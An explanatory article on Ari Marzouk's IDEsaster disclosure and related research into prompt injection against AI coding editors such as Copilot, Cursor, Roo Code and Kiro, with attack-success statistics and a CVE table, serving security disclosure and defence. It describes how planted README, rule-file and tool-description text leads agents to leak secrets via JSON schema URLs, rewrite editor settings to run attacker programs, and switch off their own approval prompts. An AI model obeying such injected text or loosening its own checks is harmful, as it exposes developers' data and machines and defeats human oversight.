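# IDEsaster: Ari Marzouk's research on prompt injection in AI coding editors

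## AI coding editors and the attacks known before IDEsaster

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published "IDEsaster: A Novel Vulnerability Class in AI IDEs", which disclosed more than thirty security flaws in AI coding products. An AI IDE is a code editor with an AI agent, built in or added on, that can read and change files and run commands. Marzouk showed that text planted in a programming project can lead the agent to trigger ordinary editor features in ways that leak private data or run an attacker's code.

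Marzouk's background is in offensive security, which means attacking computer systems to test or exploit them. According to *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a Resilient Cyber podcast interview, Marzouk had worked in the field for about ten years, the last two or three on AI security. Marzouk's employers were Israeli military intelligence, the spyware maker NSO Group, the software company Salesforce and, at the time of the interview, Microsoft. Some of the affected products come from Marzouk's own employer, since Microsoft makes Visual Studio Code, the editor on which many AI IDEs are built, and owns GitHub, which makes the coding agent Copilot.

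### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, and a coding agent adds software that turns some of that text into actions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a design that the main products share: a model at the centre, a component that executes tools, a registry of add-on capabilities, and connections to the file system, the command line and the web.

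When a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, for example, the software sends the model that request, the maker's standing instructions and some material from the workspace, which is the project folder open in the editor. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to read a file, write a file or run a command. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text collected so far and sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next call. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Everything the agent has read so far is part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

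Before running a tool call, the software can ask the user to confirm it. Security researchers call this human approval, or a "human in the loop". Asking every time would make the agent tiresome to use, so makers exempt some calls by default and let users exempt more, which is known as auto-approval. In mid-2025, Copilot could write to files in the workspace without asking, and many developers also turned off the prompts for terminal commands.

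### Prompt injection and its routes in

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example from outside programming. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user tells an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker does not have to target a particular person and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

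Such text can appear in many parts of a software project. Most projects have a README, a file that introduces the code and often explains how to install it. Many now also have rule files, which contain standing instructions for the agent on style and procedure, and which developers copy from public collections without much scrutiny. File names can also contain such text, because an agent reads them when it lists a folder. So can web pages that the agent consults, and bug reports. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found a bug report on GitHub that looked to human readers like an ordinary complaint about a crash. Its raw text also included a comment, invisible on the page, with instructions for the project's own AI agent to copy out an access token.

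A less obvious source of prompt injection is MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each tool has a description that the model reads to decide when to use it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) explains how an attacker can poison that description, for instance by adding that the agent must first read the developer's private login key and pass it to another tool. The added text can take effect before the tool runs, even if the tool's code is harmless.

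Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the maker's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every file as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text they process. A database, by contrast, can receive a query and a customer's data through separate channels, so that it never executes the data. Developers can train a model to give the maker's instructions the most weight and outside content the least, but Maloyan and Namiot judge that this reduces attacks without ending them.

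Coding makes the separation even harder because the agent is supposed to obey some of what it finds. A rule file consists of instructions, and a README may list installation commands for someone to follow. The words "run this command first" may be good advice in one project and an attack in another. Nakibly and Babo had this problem when they sorted hidden text on GitHub. They had to define an attack by whose agent it worked against, because the wording alone could not distinguish attacks from legitimate instructions.

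### The three earlier attack chains

According to Marzouk's post, security researchers had previously thought of an AI IDE as a model, its tools and its agent settings, which control things such as which actions need approval. Marzouk describes three attack chains that follow from this view. All three begin with prompt injection but differ in what the hijacked agent does next.

In one attack chain, the agent calls a tool that has a bug. For example, a tool meant to open files in a single folder may check paths badly, so a crafted request can reach the rest of the disk. In another, the attacker misuses tools that work as intended. The agent reads a file of passwords, then sends the contents out with a command meant for something harmless, such as looking up an internet address. In the third, the agent uses a legitimate tool to change its own settings, after which it can do things that previously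 needed the user's consent.

A maker can address each of these attacks within its own product by fixing the tool, limiting what it may do, or blocking the agent's access to the settings file. Neither the attacks nor the fixes involve the base IDE, the editor underneath, and that gap became the subject of IDEsaster.

### A worked case: the Copilot approval flaw

The clearest example of an agent changing its own settings is CVE-2025-53773 (a CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). *GitHub Copilot*, an August 2025 post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, explains how the vulnerability worked.

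Rehberger noticed that Copilot, running in Visual Studio Code, could create and change files in the workspace without approval, and that it wrote its edits straight to disk instead of holding them for review. These files included the project's settings file, where a single line could switch off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation. The option was experimental, but it came with the standard release.

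The attack needed only planted text, which Rehberger put in a source file for convenience. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, the agent followed the planted instructions and added that line. The new setting took effect immediately. The agent then followed an instruction to run a terminal command, and no confirmation prompt appeared. In Rehberger's demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to prove remote code execution, which means an attacker can run chosen code on someone else's machine. A version with invisible characters also worked, though less reliably. Maloyan and Namiot describe a more plausible disguise, in which the planted text presents the change as the recommended configuration for fixing a bug.

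Human approval gave little protection here, because Copilot required it for running commands but not for editing the file that controlled whether approval was required.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and shipped a fix in its August security update. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had found and reported the flaw separately, and Rehberger also credits Marzouk, who apparently discovered it in parallel. These separate discoveries suggest that the flaw was not especially hard to find. Rehberger also listed other files that the agent could write to with similar results, including the file that defines a project's tasks in Visual Studio Code. That file belongs to the editor, not to Copilot, so the list already goes slightly beyond the model, tools and agent settings covered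 by the older picture.

### The research of 2025

The Copilot post was part of a series that Rehberger called the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts for August 2025. They cover editors and editor extensions (Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon Q Developer, Cline, AWS Kiro), agents that run in a terminal or in the cloud (Claude Code, Devin, Google Jules, OpenHands), and ChatGPT. The same few outcomes recur. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer could leak data through internet address lookups, Cursor through diagrams, and Amp through images. Several products would run an attacker's commands. The last post presented AgentHopper, an experimental AI virus. The Copilot post had already explained the principle behind it, which is that code running on one developer's machine can plant the same instructions in that developer's other projects and publish them.

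*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper that came out of the series, reports more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. It attributes them more to design habits than to individual mistakes: makers relied on the model's output as a security control, isolated their agents poorly and in some cases provided no human approval step. Some vendors fixed the flaws quickly, while others were slow or did nothing.

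Rehberger's cases prove that particular attacks were possible, but they don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Your AI, My Shell*. They wrote 314 payloads, each describing in neutral wording a hostile action from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They put each payload in a rule file, under a heading that called it a mandatory first step "for debugging purposes". A script then opened a real project in Cursor or in Visual Studio Code with Copilot, asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran.

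In Cursor's automatic mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one project that allowed comparison, the success rate was 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode, 52.2% for Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instructions to explore the system succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for instructions to send data out. Maloyan and Namiot's survey incorrectly lists data theft as the most successful category.

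The main limitation of these figures is that Liu and colleagues turned on auto-approval for everything. Their percentages therefore measure how readily the agent obeyed when it didn't need approval, not the risk to a developer who reads each prompt. They also counted a partial match between the intended and executed commands as a success, although a manual check found that 89.6% of the successes ran in full. They did test one way around the terminal prompt, which was to ask the agent to write the command into the project's own source code. In 277 of 314 tests, the agent produced a file that contained the malicious pattern, and a developer who later ran the program would have triggered it.

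The attack's success depended heavily on the payload's wording. In a smaller trial of 20 payloads, 15 worked in the standard form, but at most one worked after Liu and colleagues removed the "mandatory" heading. This is some evidence that the models resist such attacks, but an attacker can get past that resistance by trying another phrase.

### Does injection still work on newer models?

Marzouk assumes that no maker can fully prevent prompt injection, and the rest of the IDEsaster argument depends on that assumption. OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the models Liu and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025, and makers have worked hard on the problem since.

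*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the following generation, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rate in the coding scenarios was 2.51%. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, advantages that a real attacker seldom has. However, an attempt counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed what had happened.

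Later models resisted prompt injection better. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that attacks which adapt to the model's responses succeeded in coding tasks 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

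These gains do not carry over reliably from one setting to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that 140 browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all failed, but that attacks on the same models as coding agents had success rates of up to 100%. The coding attacks used "skills", packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do. VentureBeat reports the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, with no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment and 78.6% in a graphical interface without safeguards. Coding is therefore not always the weaker setting. Saban's result is probably better explained by the fact that agents are meant to obey skills, as they are rule files, so a model trained to distrust web pages has less reason to distrust a skill.

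The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured attacks from poisoned project files. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 51.3% of cases in OpenAI's Codex agent and 11.8% in another agent, OpenCode. The paper also tested a task in which the agent had to prepare the project's working environment. Across both tasks, the newer GPT-5.5 in Codex still had attack success rates of 12.5% to 45%, depending on the task and on how the user phrased the request, compared with 5.4% to 14.3% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Huang and colleagues found similar gaps among seven products that use MCP servers. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible.

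*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports the highest recent attack success rates, from a November test of coding agents controlling physical devices. Instructions hidden in emails, vendor updates and device driver output worked in 82% to 91% of cases across five model settings, including GPT-6 Astra, and no agent refused or asked for confirmation. The sample was probably small, since the percentages fit nine or ten successes out of eleven, and results from robot arms may not carry over to code editors, but the models tested are among the strongest of 2026.

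Attacks that people have posted publicly have so far been much less effective. Nakibly and Babo searched about 145 million GitHub items and found 43 attacks hidden in issues and proposed code changes. They replayed all of them against five current models, with simulated tools and one response each. Four models never complied. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight, or 19%. Small models are the natural choice for an agent that has to process every incoming bug report, so the most vulnerable model tested is also likely to encounter such attacks. As far as anyone can tell, the attackers had not tuned their wording against these models, unlike the contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, who tuned theirs against their targets.

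Marzouk's premise therefore holds, though less strongly than the 2025 numbers suggest. An injection now usually fails against the best-defended agents, and an attacker may need many attempts or a route that the maker has not trained against. But an attacker can easily plant the same text in many projects, and even though all 140 of Saban's attempts failed, that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%.

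## How ordinary editor features complete the attack

In the three earlier attack chains, the agent completed the attack itself by calling a faulty tool, misusing a sound one or loosening its own settings. In the IDEsaster chain, the agent only has to write a file. The base IDE then leaks the data or runs the attacker's program as part of its normal handling of that file. Marzouk's post explains the mechanism but leaves out the exploit prompts because some makers had not yet fixed their products.

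### Prompt injection, tool call, editor feature

The chain begins when the agent reads the attacker's text. Besides the routes already described, The Hacker News (2025), which spoke to Marzouk, lists web addresses that users paste into the chat and MCP servers that turn malicious after developers install them. If the injection works, the model makes tool calls that serve the attacker.

The attack does not always work. The security firm Tenable reports in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that a file name alone could make Copilot Chat follow hidden instructions, though not on every attempt. According to the technology news site The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to test attacks but could still trick it reliably.

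The hijacked model then makes tool calls, usually to read one file and create or change another. This doesn't require a bug in the tool, since a coding agent would be of little use if it couldn't write files. But the write must be approved, either automatically by the product or by a user who doesn't realise what the change will do.

Finally, the base IDE reacts to the file, as editors routinely do when they check code for errors, download descriptions of data formats or apply a project's settings. In this attack, the editor sends a web request to the attacker or launches a program. This happens only if the relevant feature is on and the editor acts on the file without asking. Human approval gives no protection at this point because approval prompts cover the agent's tool calls, here an edit to a text file, and not the editor's reaction to that edit.

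### One editor under many products

Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified copies of Visual Studio Code, while Copilot, Cline and Roo Code run inside it as extensions. Both kinds of product come with all the editor's features, most of which are older than any coding agent. An attacker who finds a harmful use for one of those features can try it on every product based on Visual Studio Code. The products may use different models and tool names, but the attack only requires each agent to write the same kind of file. JetBrains editors have a similar family of products, which includes JetBrains' own agent Junie and another version of Copilot.

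Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI coding editors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years". That was reasonable when a person made the edits, because a developer has no motive to point the editor at a malicious program. It is no longer reasonable now that an agent can make the same edits in response to a stranger's text.

Marzouk was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". Not every chain works in every editor, however. The Hacker News gives a partial list of affected products for each case study, with six for the schema leak, five for the attack on editor settings and three for the attack on multi-folder workspaces. The workspace attack uses a Visual Studio Code file format, so it can't work in a JetBrains editor or in Zed, which has its own code base. The flaws extend across products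 that share a base editor, and AI IDEs are built on more than one.

A company that maintains its own copy of an editor gets risky features with the original code but has to bring over each later protection itself. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a developer points out that Visual Studio Code had added a way to limit schema downloads to trusted websites. A member of the Cursor team confirmed that Cursor did not have this control and could not give a date for adding it.

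### From a planted README to an outgoing request

Marzouk's first case study shows how a convenience feature can leak data. Many programs keep their configuration in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A JSON file can name a schema, a separate file that describes what valid data looks like, which may be on a website. The editor downloads the schema and uses it to underline mistakes and suggest entries.

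Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to get it running. The agent opens the README, which contains the attacker's instructions in a comment that is invisible on the formatted page. If the model follows them, it looks for something private, such as an access key in a configuration file, and reads it with its ordinary file-reading tool. It then writes a small JSON file with a schema address that points to the attacker's website and includes the key.

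The editor then finds the reference to a schema and requests the address, as it would for any other JSON file. The attacker's server records the request, including the key in the address, and doesn't have to send back a schema. The agent has only read a file and written a file, without calling any tool that sends data. This method suits small secrets because a web address has room for a key or a password but not for a large body of source code.

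Even without an AI agent, a hostile project could include a JSON file that made the editor contact an attacker's website. That request would reveal little, because the attacker would not know the developer's key when writing the file. An agent can copy private data such as the key into the web address, so the editor's request sends it to the attacker.

This attack works only if the agent can reach the secret and write a JSON file, and the editor downloads the schema unprompted. According to *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Cursor downloaded schemas by default and without asking for confirmation. The feature is also useful, and after Cursor disabled it, the developer on the forum complained of losing suggestions and checks even in the most basic project files.

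An agent's tools can expose more files to the attack, as happened in Roo Code. Users could forbid the agent from reading anything outside the workspace, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53097*, a search tool ignored this restriction, so a secret elsewhere on the disk could end up in the schema request. Roo Code's developers fixed the search tool, which reduced what an attacker could reach. The fix did not change the editor's request, so a secret inside the workspace could presumably still leak the same way.

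The same entry describes the flaw as moderate because an attacker must already be able to submit prompts to the agent. This reasoning assumes that prompt injection is a serious obstacle, but Marzouk does not.

### Editor settings that name a program

The second case study ends in remote code execution. Editors run outside programs for many tasks. Visual Studio Code can check code in PHP, a language for building websites, by running whichever PHP program is specified in its settings. JetBrains editors have a similar setting for Git, which tracks changes to code. A project can have its own settings file, which the editor applies when the developer works on that project.

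In the attack, the agent changes such a setting to name a file containing the attacker's code. The next time the editor needs the outside program, it runs that file instead, with the developer's permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker could trigger this quickly in Roo Code by also having the agent create a PHP file for the editor to check. PHP was only an example, and INCIBE notes multiple ways to run code through the editor's settings.

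Here too, a hostile project could arrive with the malicious settings already in place, with no need for an agent. But an agent also lets an attacker reach projects that the developer has good reason to trust, because it can read planted text elsewhere and write the malicious settings into the developer's own project.

The products let the agent's write through in different ways. Copilot wrote to workspace files without asking. Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing "dotfile", a file or folder whose name begins with a dot and which often holds settings. It did not ask before the agent created a new one, as NVD's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) explains, so the attack needed a project without an editor settings file. In Zed, an agent could bypass the permission check and create or change a project's configuration file, which led to commands running on the user's machine, according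 to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025).

### The settings file for multi-folder workspaces

Marzouk's third case study shows that protecting the project's settings file was not enough to stop the attack. Visual Studio Code lets a developer open several folders together as one workspace and stores the list of folders in a separate workspace file, which can also contain editor settings. An agent that is not allowed to edit the project's settings file can write the dangerous setting in the workspace file instead, with the same result.

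NVD's *CVE-2025-61590* describes the workspace file in Cursor as a bypass of the previous vulnerability. The attack requires a workspace file that the agent can write to. These files are used for working on several folders at once, and a developer can have one without ever having saved it, because Visual Studio Code automatically creates an untitled workspace file with the folders and settings of the current session.

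Roo Code had the same gap. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58372* (2025), it protected the folder that holds the usual settings file but did not protect workspace files in the same way. INCIBE says an attacker could add tasks, which are commands the editor runs for the project, and the editor could run them automatically when the user reopened the workspace. The Hacker News reports that the attack works without reopening anything. Both accounts can be true because the agent could write either settings or tasks, and INCIBE mentions reopening only for tasks.

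Cursor and Roo Code had both restricted writes to some settings files but missed another. To restrict them all, an AI IDE's maker has to know everywhere the base IDE reads settings from, and for most AI IDEs another company decides where that is. A new editor feature can add a settings file that the AI product's safeguards don't cover.

### How much depends on auto-approval

Both code-execution cases require the agent to write files without asking for approval. The Hacker News reports that this was the default for files inside the workspace, so a developer who had changed no settings could be vulnerable. It may not have been the default in every editor, since both of INCIBE's entries for Roo Code apply only if the victim had auto-approval for writes enabled.

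The Hacker News does not list this condition for the schema leak, although the agent still has to write the JSON file. If the product required approval for that write, the developer would see an edit containing a strange web address. An attentive developer might question the address, but nothing in the edit would look like a command.

Many developers choose auto-approval even where it is not the default. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Your AI, My Shell*, surveyed users of AI IDEs for *Cuckoo Attack*. They found that 64 used auto-approval, just over half of the sample, which the paper gives as 124 people in one place and 112 in another. Of those 64, 49 understood the risk, and 44 of the 49 said they would or might continue anyway. The team recruited participants through professional networks and forums, so the exact shares may not hold for developers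 in general, but the results suggest that ignorance of the risk is not the main reason people use auto-approval.

The survey also suggests that approval prompts would not stop some attacks. About 73% of respondents had let an agent update their editor settings or were willing to. A developer who has asked for a change to a settings file may not notice an extra line in it. With auto-approval off, the team's own test attack needed between one and five confirmations. In Cline, the user might have to confirm up to four actions, only one of which concerned the malicious instruction.

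It also matters when the editor asks for confirmation. Copilot and Trae, ByteDance's AI IDE, both applied an agent's edits before the user had confirmed them. This is acceptable if the worst outcome is bad code, which the developer can undo. It is much less safe when the editor reacts to the changed file immediately, because reverting the edit does not undo a web request already sent or the effects of a program that has already run.

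### How new was the chain?

Marzouk's title calls IDEsaster "a novel vulnerability class", but other researchers had already described parts of it. The closest work is *Cuckoo Attack*, which appeared in September 2025, three months before Marzouk's post. Like Marzouk, Liu and colleagues noticed that an agent can plant something harmless-looking in a configuration file that other software runs later. In their main example, the user asks the agent to install an MCP server from a copy of a real project whose README the attacker has altered. The agent makes the expected change to the MCP configuration file but includes an extra command, which runs each time the agent starts the server. The real server starts too, so nothing seems broken and the developer has no reason to look at the file again.

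The attack ran commands in eight of nine combinations of agent and editor. It failed only in Cursor, which the team thinks filtered out the characters that join two commands. The paper also lists eleven kinds of configuration file that could carry an attack, including Visual Studio Code's settings and task files. It describes this as a new type of weakness and proposes an entry for it in the public catalogue of weakness types.

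However, the end-to-end test in *Cuckoo Attack* used only the MCP configuration file, which tells an agent which servers to start. In Marzouk's terms, this file is an agent setting. *Cuckoo Attack* named the editor's own files as possible carriers but did not demonstrate an attack through them. It also has nothing comparable to the schema leak, because its search covered only files that can contain commands.

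Rehberger had come close to describing Marzouk's chain a month earlier. In his Copilot post on Embrace The Red, he listed Visual Studio Code's task file among other risky files. It fits the chain exactly, but he gave it only a sentence. He also warned that one agent could rewrite another's configuration, since developers often use several agents in the same project.

Marzouk has a stronger claim to priority than the December publication suggests. NVD published its entry on Cursor's schema downloads on 11 June 2025, the same day that the *Cuckoo Attack* team says it first reported its findings. INCIBE's entry on the PHP setting in Roo Code dates from 7 July, before Rehberger's post. The Hacker News lists both flaws among the IDEsaster findings and reports that Marzouk discovered the flaws over the preceding six months. The individual mechanisms were therefore public by the summer, and the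 December post connected them.

Marzouk says the chain is new because it uses features that many products share, while earlier attacks changed the agent settings of one product. This distinction is less clear for the attack on editor settings. In Visual Studio Code, the same project file holds Copilot's approval setting and the path to the PHP program, so the two attacks may differ by a single line. Published accounts therefore mix them up. The Hacker News lists CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot flaw that Rehberger described, under Marzouk's second case study. Maloyan and Namiot use the approval-setting attack as their main example of IDEsaster, although Marzouk contrasts the new chain with attacks of that kind.

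The distinction still matters in practice, because if Copilot's makers had only stopped the agent from changing the approval setting, it could still have changed the path to the PHP program. *Cuckoo Attack* also worked across many products, but it depended on each one handling its MCP configuration carelessly. In Marzouk's cases, the dangerous behaviour comes from the base IDE working as designed.

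The schema leak has the best claim to be new. It most resembles the leaks through images and diagrams in Rehberger's August series, which also relied on software fetching something from the web to display it. Marzouk found the same weakness in an editor feature that has no connection with AI and does not run commands, so a maker looking for dangerous settings would have had little reason to check it.

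## Affected products and what their makers did

Marzouk's case studies cover fourteen combinations of product and attack across seven products, and ten of the fourteen have a CVE. The details below come from the CVE records in the catalogue MITRE runs, such as *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), and from *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from AWS, the Amazon cloud computing business that makes Kiro.

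The severity scores use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. If a flaw has two scores, the first is from the product's maker or GitHub, which issues CVEs for many smaller makers, and the second is from NVD. The dates are when the records appeared, except for Kiro's, which is the release date. A fix may have reached users before its record appeared.

| Product | Case study | CVE | Severity | Fixed version | Date | Response |
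|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Schema leak | None | – | – | – | No CVE; Visual Studio Code now has a list of trusted schema sites |
| GitHub Copilot | Editor settings | CVE-2025-53773 | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 | 12 Aug 2025 | User must turn on auto-approval explicitly |
| GitHub Copilot | Workspace file | CVE-2025-64660 | 8.0 | Visual Studio Code 1.106.2 | 20 Nov 2025 | Access control fix |
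| Cursor | Schema leak | CVE-2025-49150 | 5.9 | 0.51.0 | 11 June 2025 | Schema downloads off by default |
| Cursor | Editor settings | CVE-2025-54130 | 7.5 / 9.8 | 1.3.9 | 5 Aug 2025 | Fix for unapproved new settings files |
| Cursor | Workspace file | CVE-2025-61590 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 3 Oct 2025 | Fix for writes to workspace files |
| Roo Code | Schema leak | CVE-2025-53097 | 5.9 / 7.5 | 3.20.3 | 27 June 2025 | Search tool now respects the workspace limit |
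| Roo Code | Editor settings | CVE-2025-53536 | 8.1 | 3.22.6 | 7 July 2025 | Fix for writes to settings files |
| Roo Code | Workspace file | CVE-2025-58372 | 8.1 / 9.8 | 3.26.0 | 5 Sept 2025 | Fix for writes to workspace files |
| JetBrains Junie | Schema leak | CVE-2025-58335 | 5.5 / 7.5 | 243.284.50, 251.284.50, 252.284.50 | 28 Aug 2025 | Fix to the project search function |
| Zed | Editor settings | CVE-2025-55012 | 8.5 (CVSS 4.0) | 0.197.3 | 11 Aug 2025 | Fix for a bypass of the permission check |
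| Kiro | Schema leak | None | – | 0.1.42 | 1 Aug 2025 | Approval prompt in Supervised mode |
| Claude Code | Schema leak | None | – | – | – | Warning in the documentation |
| Claude Code | Editor settings | None | – | – | – | Warning in the documentation |

The records for Cursor, Roo Code and Zed describe attacks that match the case studies. Microsoft's record for Copilot and JetBrains' record for Junie are much vaguer. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), from a public vulnerability database, attributes Copilot's workspace flaw to "improper access control" without mentioning prompt injection or workspace files. For Junie, GCVE (2025) mentions only that information could leak through a search function. The link between these two CVEs and the case studies therefore depends on Marzouk's account.

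Microsoft's record for the other Copilot flaw omits Visual Studio Code, where Rehberger demonstrated the attack. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate program, as affected. A company that checked its copies of Visual Studio Code against this record would find no match.

### What the headline figures count

Marzouk's totals of more than thirty flaws and 24 CVEs cover the whole research project, including flaws found with the three earlier attack chains, so they don't count IDEsaster attacks alone. The case studies name ten CVEs, leaving at least fourteen that readers cannot link to the new chain. Another researcher, thelicato, reported one of the ten, the workspace flaw in Roo Code.

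Marzouk includes Windsurf, Cline and Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent) in his summary of affected products but does not list them in any case study. They may have been vulnerable to the new chain or only to an older one.

Marzouk also states that 100% of the tested applications were vulnerable. No list of the tests has been published, so nobody else can check how many products this covers or whether one successful attack was enough to count. The case studies support a more modest claim, with Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code appearing in all three, Claude Code in two, and Junie, Zed and Kiro in one each. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Marzouk as writing that the attack affects "millions of users". That figure can only be the number of people who use the products, not the number who have been attacked.

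In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot mistakenly credited IDEsaster with "30+ CVEs", although they correctly wrote "30+ vulnerabilities" elsewhere in the paper. Their table of selected CVEs describes Cursor's schema leak as remote code execution through MCP, but the GCVE record, *Cursor Agent Potentially Leaks Information using JSON schema* (2025), describes only a data leak. The table also includes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI that no case study mentions, though it could be one of the other CVEs in Marzouk's total.

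### Cursor's changed default

Cursor responded to the schema leak by turning off schema downloads. Of all the fixes in the table, this one acts most directly on the base IDE, because it stops the web request regardless of what the agent has written. Roo Code's developers had less control. GCVE's *Roo Code extension vulnerable to Potential Information Leakage via JSON Schema* (2025) explains that the download setting belongs to Visual Studio Code, which enables it by default, and that the developers' fix covered only Roo Code's own search tool.

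In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, the forum thread about the lost suggestions and checks, a member of the Cursor team suggested keeping downloads off in general and turning them on in each trusted project's settings file. The developer who had complained pointed out that an agent hijacked inside a trusted project could still read and leak files from anywhere on the machine. The team member agreed that the setting was "not a full security control".

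If a project's settings file can turn schema downloads back on, so can an agent that can write to that file. Until version 1.3.9, Cursor's agent could create a project settings file without approval, so in principle an attacker could have had it re-enable downloads and then leak data. The records for the two fixes appeared eight weeks apart, so Cursor's safer default may have been easy to undo for much of that summer.

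### The settings fix and the workspace bypass

Cursor 1.3.9 blocked the attack through new settings files. Two months later, NVD's *CVE-2025-61590 Detail* described how an attacker could bypass that fix by having the agent write to a workspace file. The bypass worked in every version up to 1.6, and version 1.7 fixed it. MITRE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the bypass a score of 7.5, the same as the original flaw, because the attacker gains the same control over the machine.

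Cursor may have missed the workspace file because its name doesn't begin with a dot. Cursor's earlier approval rule applied to dotfiles, so it would have let the agent write to "untitled.code-workspace", the workspace file that Visual Studio Code creates automatically. This is only a guess, because the records don't explain how the first fix worked.

Roo Code and Copilot also needed a second fix for the workspace file. The two records were 59 days apart for Cursor, 60 for Roo Code and 100 for Copilot.

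Roo Code was the first to publish its workspace fix. Its record, GCVE's *Roo Code* (2025), was published on 5 September and described the attack. Cursor's record followed four weeks later and Microsoft's eleven weeks later. Until those two makers shipped their own fixes, anyone who read the Roo Code record could have tried the same file against their products. A maker can normally publish a flaw safely once its own users have a fix, but when several products share the flaw, the first maker to publish also gives attackers something to try against its competitors' products.

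Zed needed only one patch, which closed the bypass of its permission check. For people who could not update, GCVE's *Zed AI Agent Remote Code Execution* (2025) suggests limiting the agent's file access or not sending it any prompts.

### AWS's bulletin and Kiro's two modes

Marzouk's post cites AWS bulletin AWS-2025-019 among its results, but the bulletin is mainly a reply to Rehberger. It lists four posts from the Month of AI Bugs, three about Amazon Q Developer and one about Kiro. In the bulletin, AWS thanks Embrace The Red, the security firm HiddenLayer, and MaccariTA (a name Marzouk also publishes under), but doesn't specify who reported what.

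In July 2025, AWS made Amazon Q ask for approval before running three common commands for finding and printing text, and then did the same for two network commands that could leak data through DNS lookups. Amazon Q had previously run all five without asking.

Kiro's flaw was closer to Marzouk's second case study. In both Autopilot and Supervised modes, the agent could run an attacker's code by writing to Kiro's own settings or its MCP settings. Since version 0.1.42, Kiro has asked for approval for these actions in Supervised mode. AWS announced no such prompt for Autopilot, so users of that mode presumably got no new protection. The schema leak is the only case study that lists Kiro, but AWS's bulletin doesn't mention schemas, so it doesn't show whether AWS fixed that leak.

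AWS's bulletin lists version 0.1.42 as both affected and fixed, which is probably a mistake. It also describes the Kiro attack as requiring "local system access to inject instructions", but Rehberger calls it indirect prompt injection in the title of his post, and that kind of attack needs no such access. An administrator who took AWS's wording literally would underestimate the risk.

AWS published the bulletin on 7 October 2025, more than two months after the Kiro release, and gave no CVE for any of these flaws. Many companies find outdated software by checking installed versions against CVE records, and that check would not flag an old copy of Kiro.

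### Claude Code's warning

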